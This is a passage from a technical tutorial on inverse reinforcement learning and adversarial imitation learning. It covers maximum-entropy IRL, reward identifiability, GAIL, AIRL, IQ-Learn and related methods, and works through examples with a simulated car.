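The van's expert drives erratically once in eight runs, and if we assume the expert acts perfectly, only a zero reward can explain that. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) allows for mistakes and also settles which policy to choose when several match the expert's totals. It picks the most random distribution over runs whose average totals match the expert's, so that the learner shows no preferences beyond those in the data.

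In a world without chance, let $f(\tau)$ be the feature totals of run $\tau$, and $\hat F_E$ the average of the recordings. The problem is to maximize the entropy $-\sum_\tau p(\tau) \log p(\tau)$ subject to $\sum_\tau p(\tau) f(\tau) = \hat F_E$. Attaching a multiplier to each feature's constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)}.$$

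The multipliers $\theta$ act as reward weights. Runs with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a run's probability by $e$. The average log-likelihood of the recordings is $\theta \cdot \hat F_E - \log Z(\theta)$, and its gradient is

$$\hat F_E - \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) f(\tau),$$

the expert's feature totals minus the learner's. The learner raises the weight of any feature that the expert collects more of, and the gradient reaches zero when the totals match.

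With $\theta = 0$, the van's three runs are equally likely and average 4.67 on each feature. The gradient is $(6, 5) - (4.67, 4.67) = (1.33, 0.33)$, so both weights rise, with punctuality's rising more than safety's. They settle at about 0.17 and 0.14. Under these weights, Fast is four times as likely as Erratic and Careful is three times as likely, as in the recordings. In this model, the expert cares about both features, and the one bad run happened by chance.

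Listing every run is impossible in larger problems, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the averages in two passes, both of which use $P$. A backward pass from the end of the run adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each state, which gives the probability of each action. A forward pass then computes how often the learner visits each state.

They tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a map with over 300,000 road segments. On trips held out from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the actual one, compared with 72.4% for predicting the fastest route and 77.7% for the best competing learned model. The gain over that model was small but statistically significant.

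The competing model bases the probability of each turn on the value of the best route after it. If three routes are equally good and two of them share the first turn, it gives those two a probability of 25% each and the third 50%, while maximum entropy gives each route one third.

### When outcomes depend on chance

The road map involves no chance. For problems that do, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied $e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)}$ by the transition probabilities along the run, an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behavior. When chance matters, the formula favors risky actions. Suppose a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns 2 or −2 with equal probability. Both average 0, but the formula gives the risky action a probability of 79%, because the exponential gives the lucky outcome far more weight than the unlucky one.

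Maximizing the entropy of whole runs exactly has a similar flaw, because that entropy includes the environment's randomness as well as the learner's (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). If one action has only one possible outcome, another leads to a coin toss, and all rewards are equal, the learner can maximize the entropy by taking the uncertain action two times in three, which makes the three possible runs equally likely.

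The remedy comes from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. *Causal entropy*, written $\mathcal{E}(\pi)$ here, counts only the randomness of each action given what the learner knows at that step. In the example with equal rewards, the learner now picks each action half the time. The new problem is to maximize $\mathcal{E}(\pi)$ subject to $F(\pi) = \hat F_E$. Attaching multipliers as before gives

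$$\min_\theta \max_\pi \; \mathcal{E}(\pi) + \theta \cdot \bigl[ F(\pi) - \hat F_E \bigr].$$

For fixed weights, the learner solves the inner problem by working backward from the last step:

$$Q_h(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}(s'),$$
$$V_h(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q_h(s,a)}, \qquad \pi_h(a \mid s) = e^{Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s)}.$$

The learner now takes an ordinary average over chance outcomes, so lucky ones no longer get extra weight. It then uses $P$ again to compute $F(\pi)$ and moves $\theta$ in the direction $\hat F_E - F(\pi)$, the same gradient as before.

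### How fast the estimate improves

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this last method under the name min-max inverse reinforcement learning. They multiply the entropy by a constant $\beta$, which sets how random the expert is assumed to be, and choose the weights that minimize

$$L(\theta) = \max_\pi \bigl[ \theta \cdot F(\pi) + \beta\, \mathcal{E}(\pi) \bigr] - \theta \cdot \hat F_E.$$

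The loss $L$ measures how far the recordings fall short of the best possible behavior under $\theta$. Earlier error bounds for such methods shrank only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with enough demonstrations, the KL divergence between the expert's distribution of runs and the learner's, which is zero when the two are the same, shrinks as $1/N$. If no reward in the class fits the expert exactly, this rate applies to the amount by which the learner's divergence exceeds that of the best reward in the class.

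The proof relies on the loss being bowl-shaped. The recordings enter the loss only through $\theta \cdot \hat F_E$, so an error in the feature totals tilts the bowl without changing its curvature. A tilt of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ moves the minimum by about as much. Near the minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance from it, so the excess loss is only of order $1/N$. Most of the technical work is showing that the curvature changes slowly enough for this argument to hold.

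The weights therefore still have errors of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. The expected reward may also have errors of this order, since a KL divergence of $D$ limits the imitation gap only to about $H\sqrt{D/2}$. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' finding that $1/\sqrt{N}$ error is unavoidable in general when the expert acts partly at random.

The rate alone also doesn't favor inverse reinforcement learning over behavior cloning. When transitions are deterministic and a reward in the class fits the expert, inverse reinforcement learning achieves a divergence of order $d/N$. Behavior cloning achieves the same rate when the expert's policy has a similarly simple form in $d$ features. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the choice depends on whether the reward or the policy is easier to describe with a few numbers. For example, a taxi driver's road preferences fit in a short list of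 weights, but a table of the correct turn at every junction for every destination would be enormous.

When transitions are random, the method can attribute chance outcomes to the expert's preferences. If the recordings happen to include unusually many slips onto Verge, they show fewer steps on Road, and the learner adjusts its weights to match. Choosing weights that maximize the probability of the recorded actions alone removes this error, but the loss is then generally not bowl-shaped and may be hard to minimize. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method is both efficient to compute and as accurate as possible in this case.

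Their result assumes known transitions. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a rate of order $1/K + 1/N$ for a learner that has a simulator instead. Their rate applies to an objective with penalties on both the reward and the policy, not to the imitation gap itself.

### What the behavior leaves open

Even unlimited demonstrations would not reveal the reward completely. Doubling every reward leaves an optimal policy unchanged, and so does adding the same constant at every step of a run of fixed length.

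*Potential-based shaping* is a less obvious change. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run, what a state adds on arrival cancels what it subtracts on departure, leaving only $-\Phi(s_1)$. This term is the same for every policy that starts in $s_1$, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, whatever the transitions are. Suppose Verge has a potential of −5 and the other places have 0. Going from Verge into Ditch now earns 5 points, which could be misread as a reward for crashing. Returning to Road earns the same 5 points, and arriving on Verge loses about 5, so the car drives exactly as it did before.

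Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what remains unknown for an expert who maximizes reward plus $\beta$ times entropy, when the policy $\pi$, the transitions and $\beta$ are all known. For any function $v$ of the state, the reward

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

produces the policy $\pi$, and no other rewards do. The function $v$ turns out to be the expert's value function, which the policy doesn't reveal. The car has three states and two actions, so its reward consists of six numbers. The policy supplies three, one action probability per state, and the other three are free.

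The terms in $v$ are a shaping term averaged over the next state under the current transitions, so they cancel only in this environment. A reward stored as a table of states and actions may therefore lead to different behavior when the transitions change.

Choosing a few features removes some of this freedom, but not always enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that two sets of weights produce the same behavior exactly when the loss is flat along the line between them. Errors in directions where the loss is almost flat add little to their bound on the error in the weights. The loss changes little with the car's weight for Verge, because no policy can change the number of visits there by much, so that weight can be badly wrong even when the bound is small.

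The inferred reward also depends on what the observer assumes about the expert's mistakes. Suppose a driver steers back from Verge 90% of the time. A model of perfect behavior allows both actions only if they are equally good, so it implies that Road and Ditch are worth the same. The entropy model gives steering back an advantage of $\log 9$, about 2.2 points, with $\beta = 1$, and 22 points with $\beta = 10$. If the observer assumes the driver is trying to lose, reversing the sign of every reward gives an equally good fit. The observer cannot tell from the recordings which model is right, because each fits the 90% exactly.

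### Watching the expert in a second environment

Observing an expert pursue the same reward under different conditions reveals more about that reward. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the expert in two environments with different transitions or discount factors can identify the reward up to a constant. The transitions must differ enough that no change to the reward, other than adding a constant, leaves both policies the same. The proof assumes that $\beta$ is known.

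Suppose the car drives forever and future rewards are discounted. Suppose also that an observer watches the expert in a second car whose controls are reversed on Verge, so steering leads to Ditch and driving straight leads to Road. If the expert changes actions to reach Road in both cars, it must be because the expert prefers Road to Ditch, not because the expert likes steering. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the two policies together determine the difference in reward between Road and Ditch to within about 0.001.

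They still do not determine the reward for being on Verge. A deduction on Road about a thousand times smaller can offset any bonus on Verge without changing either policy, because neither car lets the driver on Road choose whether to slip. An environment with that choice would reveal the reward on Verge.

In practice, observers also have to estimate the policies from limited data. Cao and colleagues warn that if two environments differ barely enough to identify the reward, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. They also give conditions under which one environment is enough, such as when the reward depends only on the state. AIRL, an adversarial method, relies on a similar restriction.

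### Reusing the reward, or reading it as intent

One reason to learn a reward is that it should carry over to new situations better than a policy does. Ziebart and colleagues' taxi model had modest success at this, since one set of weights predicted trips to many destinations, though all on the same road network. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) reviewed such models of travel in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* and found limited evidence that they predict the effects of real interventions or carry over to other networks. They point out that a reward can reproduce today's routes and still predict poorly what drivers will do after a new toll or a road closure.

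Setting $v = 0$ in the formula of Cao and colleagues gives the reward $\beta \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, which fits the expert perfectly but can fail completely when transferred to a new environment. This reward contains only the expert's policy, so a learner that maximizes it plus entropy will follow that policy whatever the transitions. In the car with reversed controls, the learner would steer on Verge as before and end up in Ditch. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that min-max inverse reinforcement learning restricted to rewards of this form is equivalent to behavior cloning with the log loss.

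A reward that depends only on the state can also fail. The reward "only Verge is good" explains the original driver's behavior as well as the true reward does, but on a road where the car can choose to leave the pavement, a car maximizing this reward would spend as much time on Verge as possible.

None of this matters for imitation in the original environment, but reading the weights as the expert's intentions is riskier. In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, one demonstrator was told to avoid collisions and to prefer the right lane to the middle and the middle to the left. The learned weights penalized collisions and favored the right lane, but they were almost the same for the middle and left lanes, 0.0078 and 0.0077. The learned policy still drove in the demonstrated style. A flexible reward can also reflect facts unrelated to preferences, including, as Tran and colleagues note, which options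 were unavailable to the traveler. For instance, if a street was closed during the recordings, the model may assign it a low reward, as if drivers disliked it.

Whether a reward is safe to reuse depends on the new environment as much as on the data. If actions there have different effects, or the expert never had some of the choices, rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well may lead to different behavior. Lazzati and Metelli address this by planning with an average of the rewards that fit (*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*). An engineer can also plan with several of these rewards separately and compare the resulting policies. If the policies disagree on an important choice, the engineer needs more demonstrations from environments where the expert faces it.

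## How do GAIL and later adversarial methods work?

Inverse reinforcement learning is slow when it has to solve a full reinforcement learning problem for every reward it tries. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon worked out which policy this procedure produces and introduced GAIL, a method that aims to learn that policy directly.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to a distance

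Ho and Ermon work with discounted runs that never end, so in this derivation $d^\pi(s,a)$ is a policy's total discounted number of visits to a state-action pair. They start from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning and add a *regularizer* $\psi$, a convex function that puts a price on each possible reward:

$$\max_r \Bigl( J_r(\pi_E) - \max_\pi \bigl[ J_r(\pi) + \mathcal{E}(\pi) \bigr] - \psi(r) \Bigr).$$

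The chosen reward maximizes the expert's lead in expected return over the best competing policy, minus a penalty on the reward function. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy that maximizes this reward plus an entropy bonus.

The inner maximum has a minus sign in front of it, so it can move outside as a minimum. By duality, the learner and the reward can also choose in the opposite order without changing the result. The entropy term makes the best policy for the final reward unique, so both orders lead to the same policy. That policy solves

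$$\min_\pi \Bigl( \max_r \Bigl[ \sum_{s,a} \bigl( d^{\pi_E}(s,a) - d^\pi(s,a) \bigr) r(s,a) - \psi(r) \Bigr] - \mathcal{E}(\pi) \Bigr).$$

The inner maximum depends only on the difference between the two occupancy measures. It acts as a distance between them, and the regularizer decides which distance it is. Inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning is therefore distribution matching with an entropy bonus, and several older methods differ only in $\psi$:

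| Price on rewards | Resulting distance | Method |
|---|---|---|
| None | Zero for a perfect match, otherwise infinite | Exact matching |
| Free between 0 and 1, forbidden elsewhere | Half the total difference in visits | Raw matching |
| Free for weighted sums of features with limited weights, forbidden elsewhere | Distance between feature totals | Abbeel and Ng |

Exact matching fails with real data. In five clean recordings, the car never visits Verge, but every policy occasionally slips there, so even the expert's policy is infinitely far from the recordings. Feature totals are easier to match, but they miss any difference the features do not describe.

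### The regularizer that produces a classifier

Ho and Ermon wanted a distance that covers all differences and still works with neural networks. Their regularizer allows only positive rewards and charges for them on the pairs that the expert visits:

$$\psi(r) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi_E}(s,a) \bigl[ r(s,a) - \log\bigl(1 - e^{-r(s,a)}\bigr) \bigr].$$

The penalty per expert visit falls from 4.6 at a reward of 0.01 to 1.4 at a reward of 0.69, then rises roughly in line with the reward. The formula thus discourages rewards near zero in places the expert visits.

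Putting this $\psi$ into the inner maximum cancels the terms $d^{\pi_E} r$ and leaves

$$\max_r \sum_{s,a} \bigl[ d^{\pi_E}(s,a) \log\bigl(1 - e^{-r(s,a)}\bigr) - d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a) \bigr].$$

Now write $D = 1 - e^{-r}$, a number between 0 and 1, so that $r = -\log(1-D)$. The expression becomes

$$\max_D \sum_{s,a} \bigl[ d^{\pi_E}(s,a) \log D(s,a) + d^\pi(s,a) \log\bigl(1 - D(s,a)\bigr) \bigr].$$

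This is the usual training objective for a classifier that estimates the probability $D$ that a state-action pair came from the expert and not from the learner. The classifier is the *discriminator*. (Ho and Ermon label the two sources the other way round, so their reward reads $-\log D$.) The best value at each pair is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{d^{\pi_E}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_E}(s,a) + d^\pi(s,a)}.$$

With this $D$, and with both occupancy measures scaled to sum to 1, the maximum equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus a constant. That divergence is the sum of the KL divergences of the expert's and the learner's distributions from their average. It is 0 when the distributions match perfectly and about 1.39 when they don't overlap. A car that always drives straight has a divergence of 0.034 from five clean recordings, and one that steers back from Verge has 0.0007, about fifty times less.

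### The training loop

GAIL does not solve either player's problem completely before turning to the other. It repeats four small steps:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and store the state-action pairs.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly, raising $D$ on the expert's recorded pairs and lowering it on the learner's.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs the reward $-\log(1-D)$.
4. Adjust the policy slightly by reinforcement learning on those rewards. Ho and Ermon use TRPO, a method that limits how far the policy can move in one step.

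GAIL's design follows generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another, the classifier, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The image network can calculate directly how each pixel should change to fool the classifier. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that GAIL instead uses the classifier's output as a reward and trains the policy to maximize it with reinforcement learning.

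Suppose the car's learner starts by driving straight everywhere. It spends 95.2 steps on Road, compared with 100 in the recordings, so an ideal discriminator gives $D = 100/(100 + 95.2)$, or 0.51, for driving straight on Road. The reward there is 0.72. In Ditch, $D$ and the reward are both 0. When the learner happens to steer on Verge, the discriminator may well give that unfamiliar step a low score, but the car then returns to Road and receives a reward of 0.72 at each step there, so the policy update favors steering on Verge.

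Once the learner and expert match exactly, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, so every pair gets the same reward of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. This reward contains no information about how to drive. It was helpful only while the learner and expert differed, so GAIL's useful product is the policy.

### The original experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks in 2016. Their experts were policies trained with TRPO on the true reward. For the simulated robots, the table shows the scores with the fewest demonstrations they tried. "Feature matching" is a neural-network version of Abbeel and Ng's method.

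| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Behavior cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 200 | 72 | 200 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |
| Reacher | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | not tested | −67.2 |

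GAIL reached at least 70% of the expert's performance in almost every test on the larger robots. Feature matching did as well as GAIL on Hopper but worse than random actions on Ant, which suggests that its fixed features missed something important there. Reacher, in which an arm moves to a target, was the exception, because cloning did better than GAIL with both 4 and 18 demonstrations.

More data narrowed the gap on some tasks. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 3,719 on HalfCheetah and 3,384 on Hopper. The demonstrations were also unusually sparse, with about 50 state-action pairs each, because only every twentieth step was kept. Kostrikov and colleagues, who repeated the setup, explain that this is done to make the task harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL on complete recordings. The experiments therefore support GAIL mainly when there is very little expert data.

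Simulated data was plentiful by comparison. Most of the robot tasks used 500 rounds of 50,000 steps, or 25 million steps each, and Humanoid used 75 million. Ho and Ermon's derivation includes an entropy bonus, but they set it to zero everywhere except in some of the Reacher tests.

### Rewards that favor long or short runs

The theory assumes runs that never end, but many simulations stop when a robot falls over or finishes its task. The program then normally gives no further reward, so the sign of the learned reward starts to matter. Three formulas are common:

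| Discriminator output $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | $\log D - \log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 4.61 | −0.01 | 4.60 |

All three rise with $D$ and are constant when the learner and expert match. Ho and Ermon use the first, but some papers use the second and call it GAIL.

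With the first formula, extra steps add to the total reward, so the learner gains by prolonging the run. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the run. The learner instead returns from state 2 to state 1 once before going through state 2 to the goal. The ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for moving from 1 to 2, 2/3 for moving to the goal, and 0 for going back, so the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns 2.44 and the expert's direct route earns 1.78.

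The second formula has the opposite effect. Suppose the car's run ended as soon as it entered Ditch. After a slip with 50 steps left, a learner that steers back and drives on at $D = 0.5$ collects a total reward of about −35. Driving into Ditch gives −4.6 even if $D$ is as low as 0.01 for that action, so the learner would get a higher total reward by crashing.

This bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every pair and trained a policy for Hopper, a one-legged robot whose run ends if it falls. The learner had no demonstrations and received a reward of 0.69 for every step it stayed up. It scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than behavior cloning achieved.

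They fix this by adding an *absorbing state*, which leads only to itself, at the end of each demonstration and simulated run, so that runs continue forever, as the theory assumes. The discriminator learns a reward for this state as for any other. If the learner matches the expert, the reward is 0.69 both before and after the end, so stopping early or late makes no difference. In tests with a simulated robot arm and 600 human demonstrations, GAIL with the positive reward failed completely, whereas the corrected method learned the task quickly.

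A single absorbing state represents every ending the same way, though. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, used small grid worlds where runs can end in success or failure. In one, the learner should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the run even if the red door is still closed. Learners trained with the absorbing-state method or the negative reward converged to poor policies in tasks of this kind. The third formula worked better because its penalties for steps unlike the expert's cancel what the learner gains by going in circles.

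However, the third formula is not neutral early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's clumsy behavior from the expert's and most rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that learners then often end their runs early to avoid further penalties. An engineer who uses any of these formulas without an absorbing state should check whether the task favors long or short runs.

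### What the later methods change

Most successors keep the aim of matching the expert's occupancy measure and replace one part of the loop:

| Method | Main change | Simulator during training |
|---|---|---|
| FAIRL | Forward KL divergence as the distance | Required |
| Wasserstein methods | A score with limited slope in place of a classifier | Required |
| AIRL | Separates a reusable reward from the rest of the score | Required |
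| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | Reuses old simulated runs and scores the absorbing state | Required, but for fewer steps |
| SQIL | Fixed rewards of 1 and 0 | Required |
| IQ-Learn | One $Q$ function in place of policy and discriminator | Optional |
| LS-IQ | IQ-Learn with bounded rewards | Required for the learner's share of the data |
| ValueDICE | Rewrites the distance so that recordings are enough | Optional |

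Discriminator-Actor-Critic (Kostrikov et al.) stores every simulated step and trains on all of them, not only those from the latest runs. The discriminator therefore compares the expert with a mixture of all past policies. In theory this requires a correction, but the method worked well without one. It needed about ten times fewer simulator steps on average.

### Other distances

The Jensen–Shannon divergence belongs to a family called *f-divergences*. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, and with occupancy measures scaled to add up to 1, the divergence is

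$$\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, f\!\left( \frac{d^{\pi_E}(s,a)}{d^\pi(s,a)} \right).$$

A classifier supplies everything the learner needs to reduce any of them, because the ideal discriminator reveals the ratio inside $f$:

$$\ell(s,a) = \log \frac{d^{\pi_E}(s,a)}{d^\pi(s,a)} = \log D(s,a) - \log\bigl(1 - D(s,a)\bigr).$$

An engineer can therefore change the divergence by changing only the formula that turns $\ell$ into a reward.

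The choice matters most when the learner can't represent the expert exactly. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, consider an expert who passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise. Suppose the learner can either always go left or use a blurred policy that goes left 30% of the time, right 30%, and into the obstacle 40%. The distances from the expert are:

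| Divergence | Always left | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, expert relative to learner | infinite | 0.51 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Reverse KL, learner relative to expert | 0.69 | infinite |

The blurred policy has the lower forward KL divergence, because forward KL is infinite when a policy leaves out anything the expert does. The safe policy has the lower reverse KL, which is infinite when a policy does anything the expert never does. The blurred policy also has the lower Jensen–Shannon divergence here, but the safe policy would have the lower one if the blurred policy hit the obstacle 80% of the time. Behavior cloning with the log loss minimizes a forward KL divergence between whole runs, which explains why it can also steer between two good options.

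*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) tested whether the direction of the divergence also explains why matching methods often outperform cloning. The paper introduced FAIRL, which uses a simulator to match occupancy measures under forward KL, and compared it with AIRL, which the paper shows minimizes reverse KL. With four thinned demonstrations of Ant, FAIRL scored 6,607, AIRL 6,024 and cloning 82. On HalfCheetah, the scores were 7,924, 8,043 and −62. The direction made little difference, so the advantage over cloning came from matching the expert's states.

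FAIRL's reward, $-\ell e^{\ell}$, is counterintuitively highest where the learner goes about 2.7 times as often as the expert. It is 0.24 at $D = 0.1$, zero at $D = 0.5$ and −19.8 at $D = 0.9$. Ghasemipour and colleagues explain that the learner first spreads out over the unlikely parts of the expert's behavior and then moves inward. Large negative rewards can destabilize training, and FAIRL did poorly in a later comparison that gave every method the same settings.

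All f-divergences compare probabilities point by point, ignoring how far apart the points are. If the expert always drives in the center of the lane, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 1.39 whether the learner is always 1 meter off or always 10 meters off. The *Wasserstein distance*, also known as the earth mover's distance, is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second, so it falls as the learner gets closer to the center. The discriminator estimates this distance by outputting a score whose slope may not exceed 1, and the learner receives that score as its reward. Ke and colleagues note that distances of this type can be measured directly from samples, whereas their estimates of f-divergences are only lower bounds.

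### AIRL and the reusable reward

GAIL's final reward is flat, so it cannot train a new policy after the environment changes. Fu, Luo and Levine tried to solve this with AIRL, introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). AIRL gives the discriminator a particular form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

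The policy's own action probability is part of the formula, so the network only has to learn $f$. The learner's reward is

$$\log D - \log(1-D) = f(s,a,s') - \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

The last term, averaged over the learner's actions, is an entropy bonus, so AIRL solves a maximum-entropy problem with $f$ as its reward. When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is 0.5, but $f$ still varies with the state and action because it equals $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. Used by itself in a new environment, this reward would only reproduce the expert's old behavior.

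The functions $g$ and $h$ are meant to prevent this. The two $h$ terms have the form of potential-based shaping, so they can absorb the part of $f$ that depends on the old transitions and leave $g$ as the reward to reuse. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that AIRL restricts $g$ to depend only on the state, and can then recover the true reward up to a constant if that reward also depends only on the state.

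This guarantee also requires suitable transitions, and *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies this condition in detail. The car example does not meet the condition because the state-only reward "only Verge is good" also fits the expert.

In the 2017 experiments, AIRL imitated the expert about as well as GAIL in the original environment and did far better when the dynamics changed. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tests the same idea in the same environments, changing either the robot or its surroundings without adding new demonstrations. The results are encouraging, but they cover only a few designed changes.

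### Doing without a discriminator

SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) drops the discriminator. It gives every recorded expert step a reward of 1 and every simulated step a reward of 0, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on equal amounts of both. If a state-action pair occurs in both sets, its average reward is $d^{\pi_E}/(d^{\pi_E}+d^\pi)$, which is also what an ideal discriminator would output. The average reward therefore falls as the learner visits the pair more often, even though the labels are fixed. Because the reward is never negative, it can favor long runs, like GAIL's.

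IQ-Learn, from 2021, replaces both players with a single $Q$ function. It uses the equations for maximum causal entropy in reverse. For any $Q$, let $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. Then there is exactly one reward for which $Q$ is correct:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

The best policy for that reward is $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$, so choosing $Q$ settles both the reward and the policy. The game becomes one maximization:

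$$\max_Q \; \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi_E}(s,a)\, r(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[ V(s_1) \bigr] - \psi(r).$$

The recordings contain states, actions and next states, so the learner can estimate all of this without a simulator. But then it has moved close to behavior cloning. Along each run, the discounted differences $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$ add up to $V(s_1)$. Replacing $V(s_1)$ by that sum over the expert's runs turns the first two terms into

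$$\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi_E}(s,a) \bigl[ Q(s,a) - V(s) \bigr] = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi_E}(s,a) \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

Maximizing this sum is the same as behavior cloning with the log loss, except for the discounting and the regularizer. With a simulator, the learner can also calculate the sum along its own runs, which adds states outside the recordings to training.

LS-IQ (least squares inverse Q-learning) changes the regularizer to penalize squared rewards on an equal mixture of expert and learner data. Penalizing them only on the expert's pairs would let the reward fall without limit wherever the learner goes and the expert doesn't. With a penalty of strength $c$, the ideal reward is $(2D-1)/c$, which lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. Fitting rewards by least squares to $1/c$ for expert data and $-1/c$ for learner data gives the same solution, so LS-IQ is also related to SQIL.

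ValueDICE can work entirely from recordings. It starts from the reverse KL divergence, whose estimate normally needs an average over the learner's visits. A substitution like the one in IQ-Learn turns that average into one over starting states:

$$\min_\pi \max_\nu \; (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[ \nu(s_1, a_1) \bigr] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\bigl[ e^{\nu(s,a) - \gamma \nu(s',a')} \bigr].$$

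The function $\nu$ plays a role similar to $Q$, and the policy chooses $a_1$ and $a'$. This is still a two-player game, but training either player requires no new runs. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of such methods that first optimize over occupancy measures and then derive the policy.

However, rewriting the objective does not add information about the transitions, so Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound for learners without access to the transitions applies to offline ValueDICE and offline IQ-Learn as well as to behavior cloning.

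### Why training is unstable

Whenever the learner or the discriminator improves, the other's problem changes. In a minimal example, the learner adjusts a number $x$ to make $xy$ smaller, while the discriminator adjusts $y$ to make it larger. Only at $x = y = 0$ can neither improve by changing its own number. If both adjust at once by a tenth of the slope, their distance from that point grows by 0.5% per step, or about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. If they take turns, as in GAIL, they circle the point without settling.

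Ho and Ermon's proof doesn't rule this out in practice. It finds the equilibrium when the occupancy measure and the reward can vary freely. Neural networks restrict both, and small gradient steps may never reach that equilibrium. Ke and colleagues found that their programs got stuck on several robot tasks. They got reliable results only by giving the true reward a 20% weight in training, which a real imitation learner cannot do. With that help, reverse KL did better than the Jensen–Shannon divergence on three robots and about equally well on three others.

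A discriminator that is too accurate causes a different problem. If it gives one of the learner's actions a probability of 0.001 and a better one 0.01, GAIL's rewards differ by only 0.009, so the policy gets almost no guidance. With $\log D$ as the reward, they differ by 2.3, but those rewards have no lower limit. In *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020) also report numerical instability when minimizing f-divergences by reinforcement learning. A common safeguard is a *gradient penalty*, which stops the discriminator's output from changing too sharply between similar inputs.

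### Searching for a better reward formula

Most work on stability has concentrated on the discriminator. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) instead searched for a better formula for turning the discriminator's output into a reward. They began with four known formulas and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combine pairs of them into new ones, written as code. For each new formula, they trained a policy on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders and measured the Wasserstein distance between its runs and the expert's. The best formulas were then combined to produce the next generation. The search covered 200 formulas in three hours.

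The winner, which they named DAIL, is

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \sigma(\ell)\, \bigl[ \tanh(\ell) + 1 \bigr], \qquad \sigma(\ell) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell}} = D.$$

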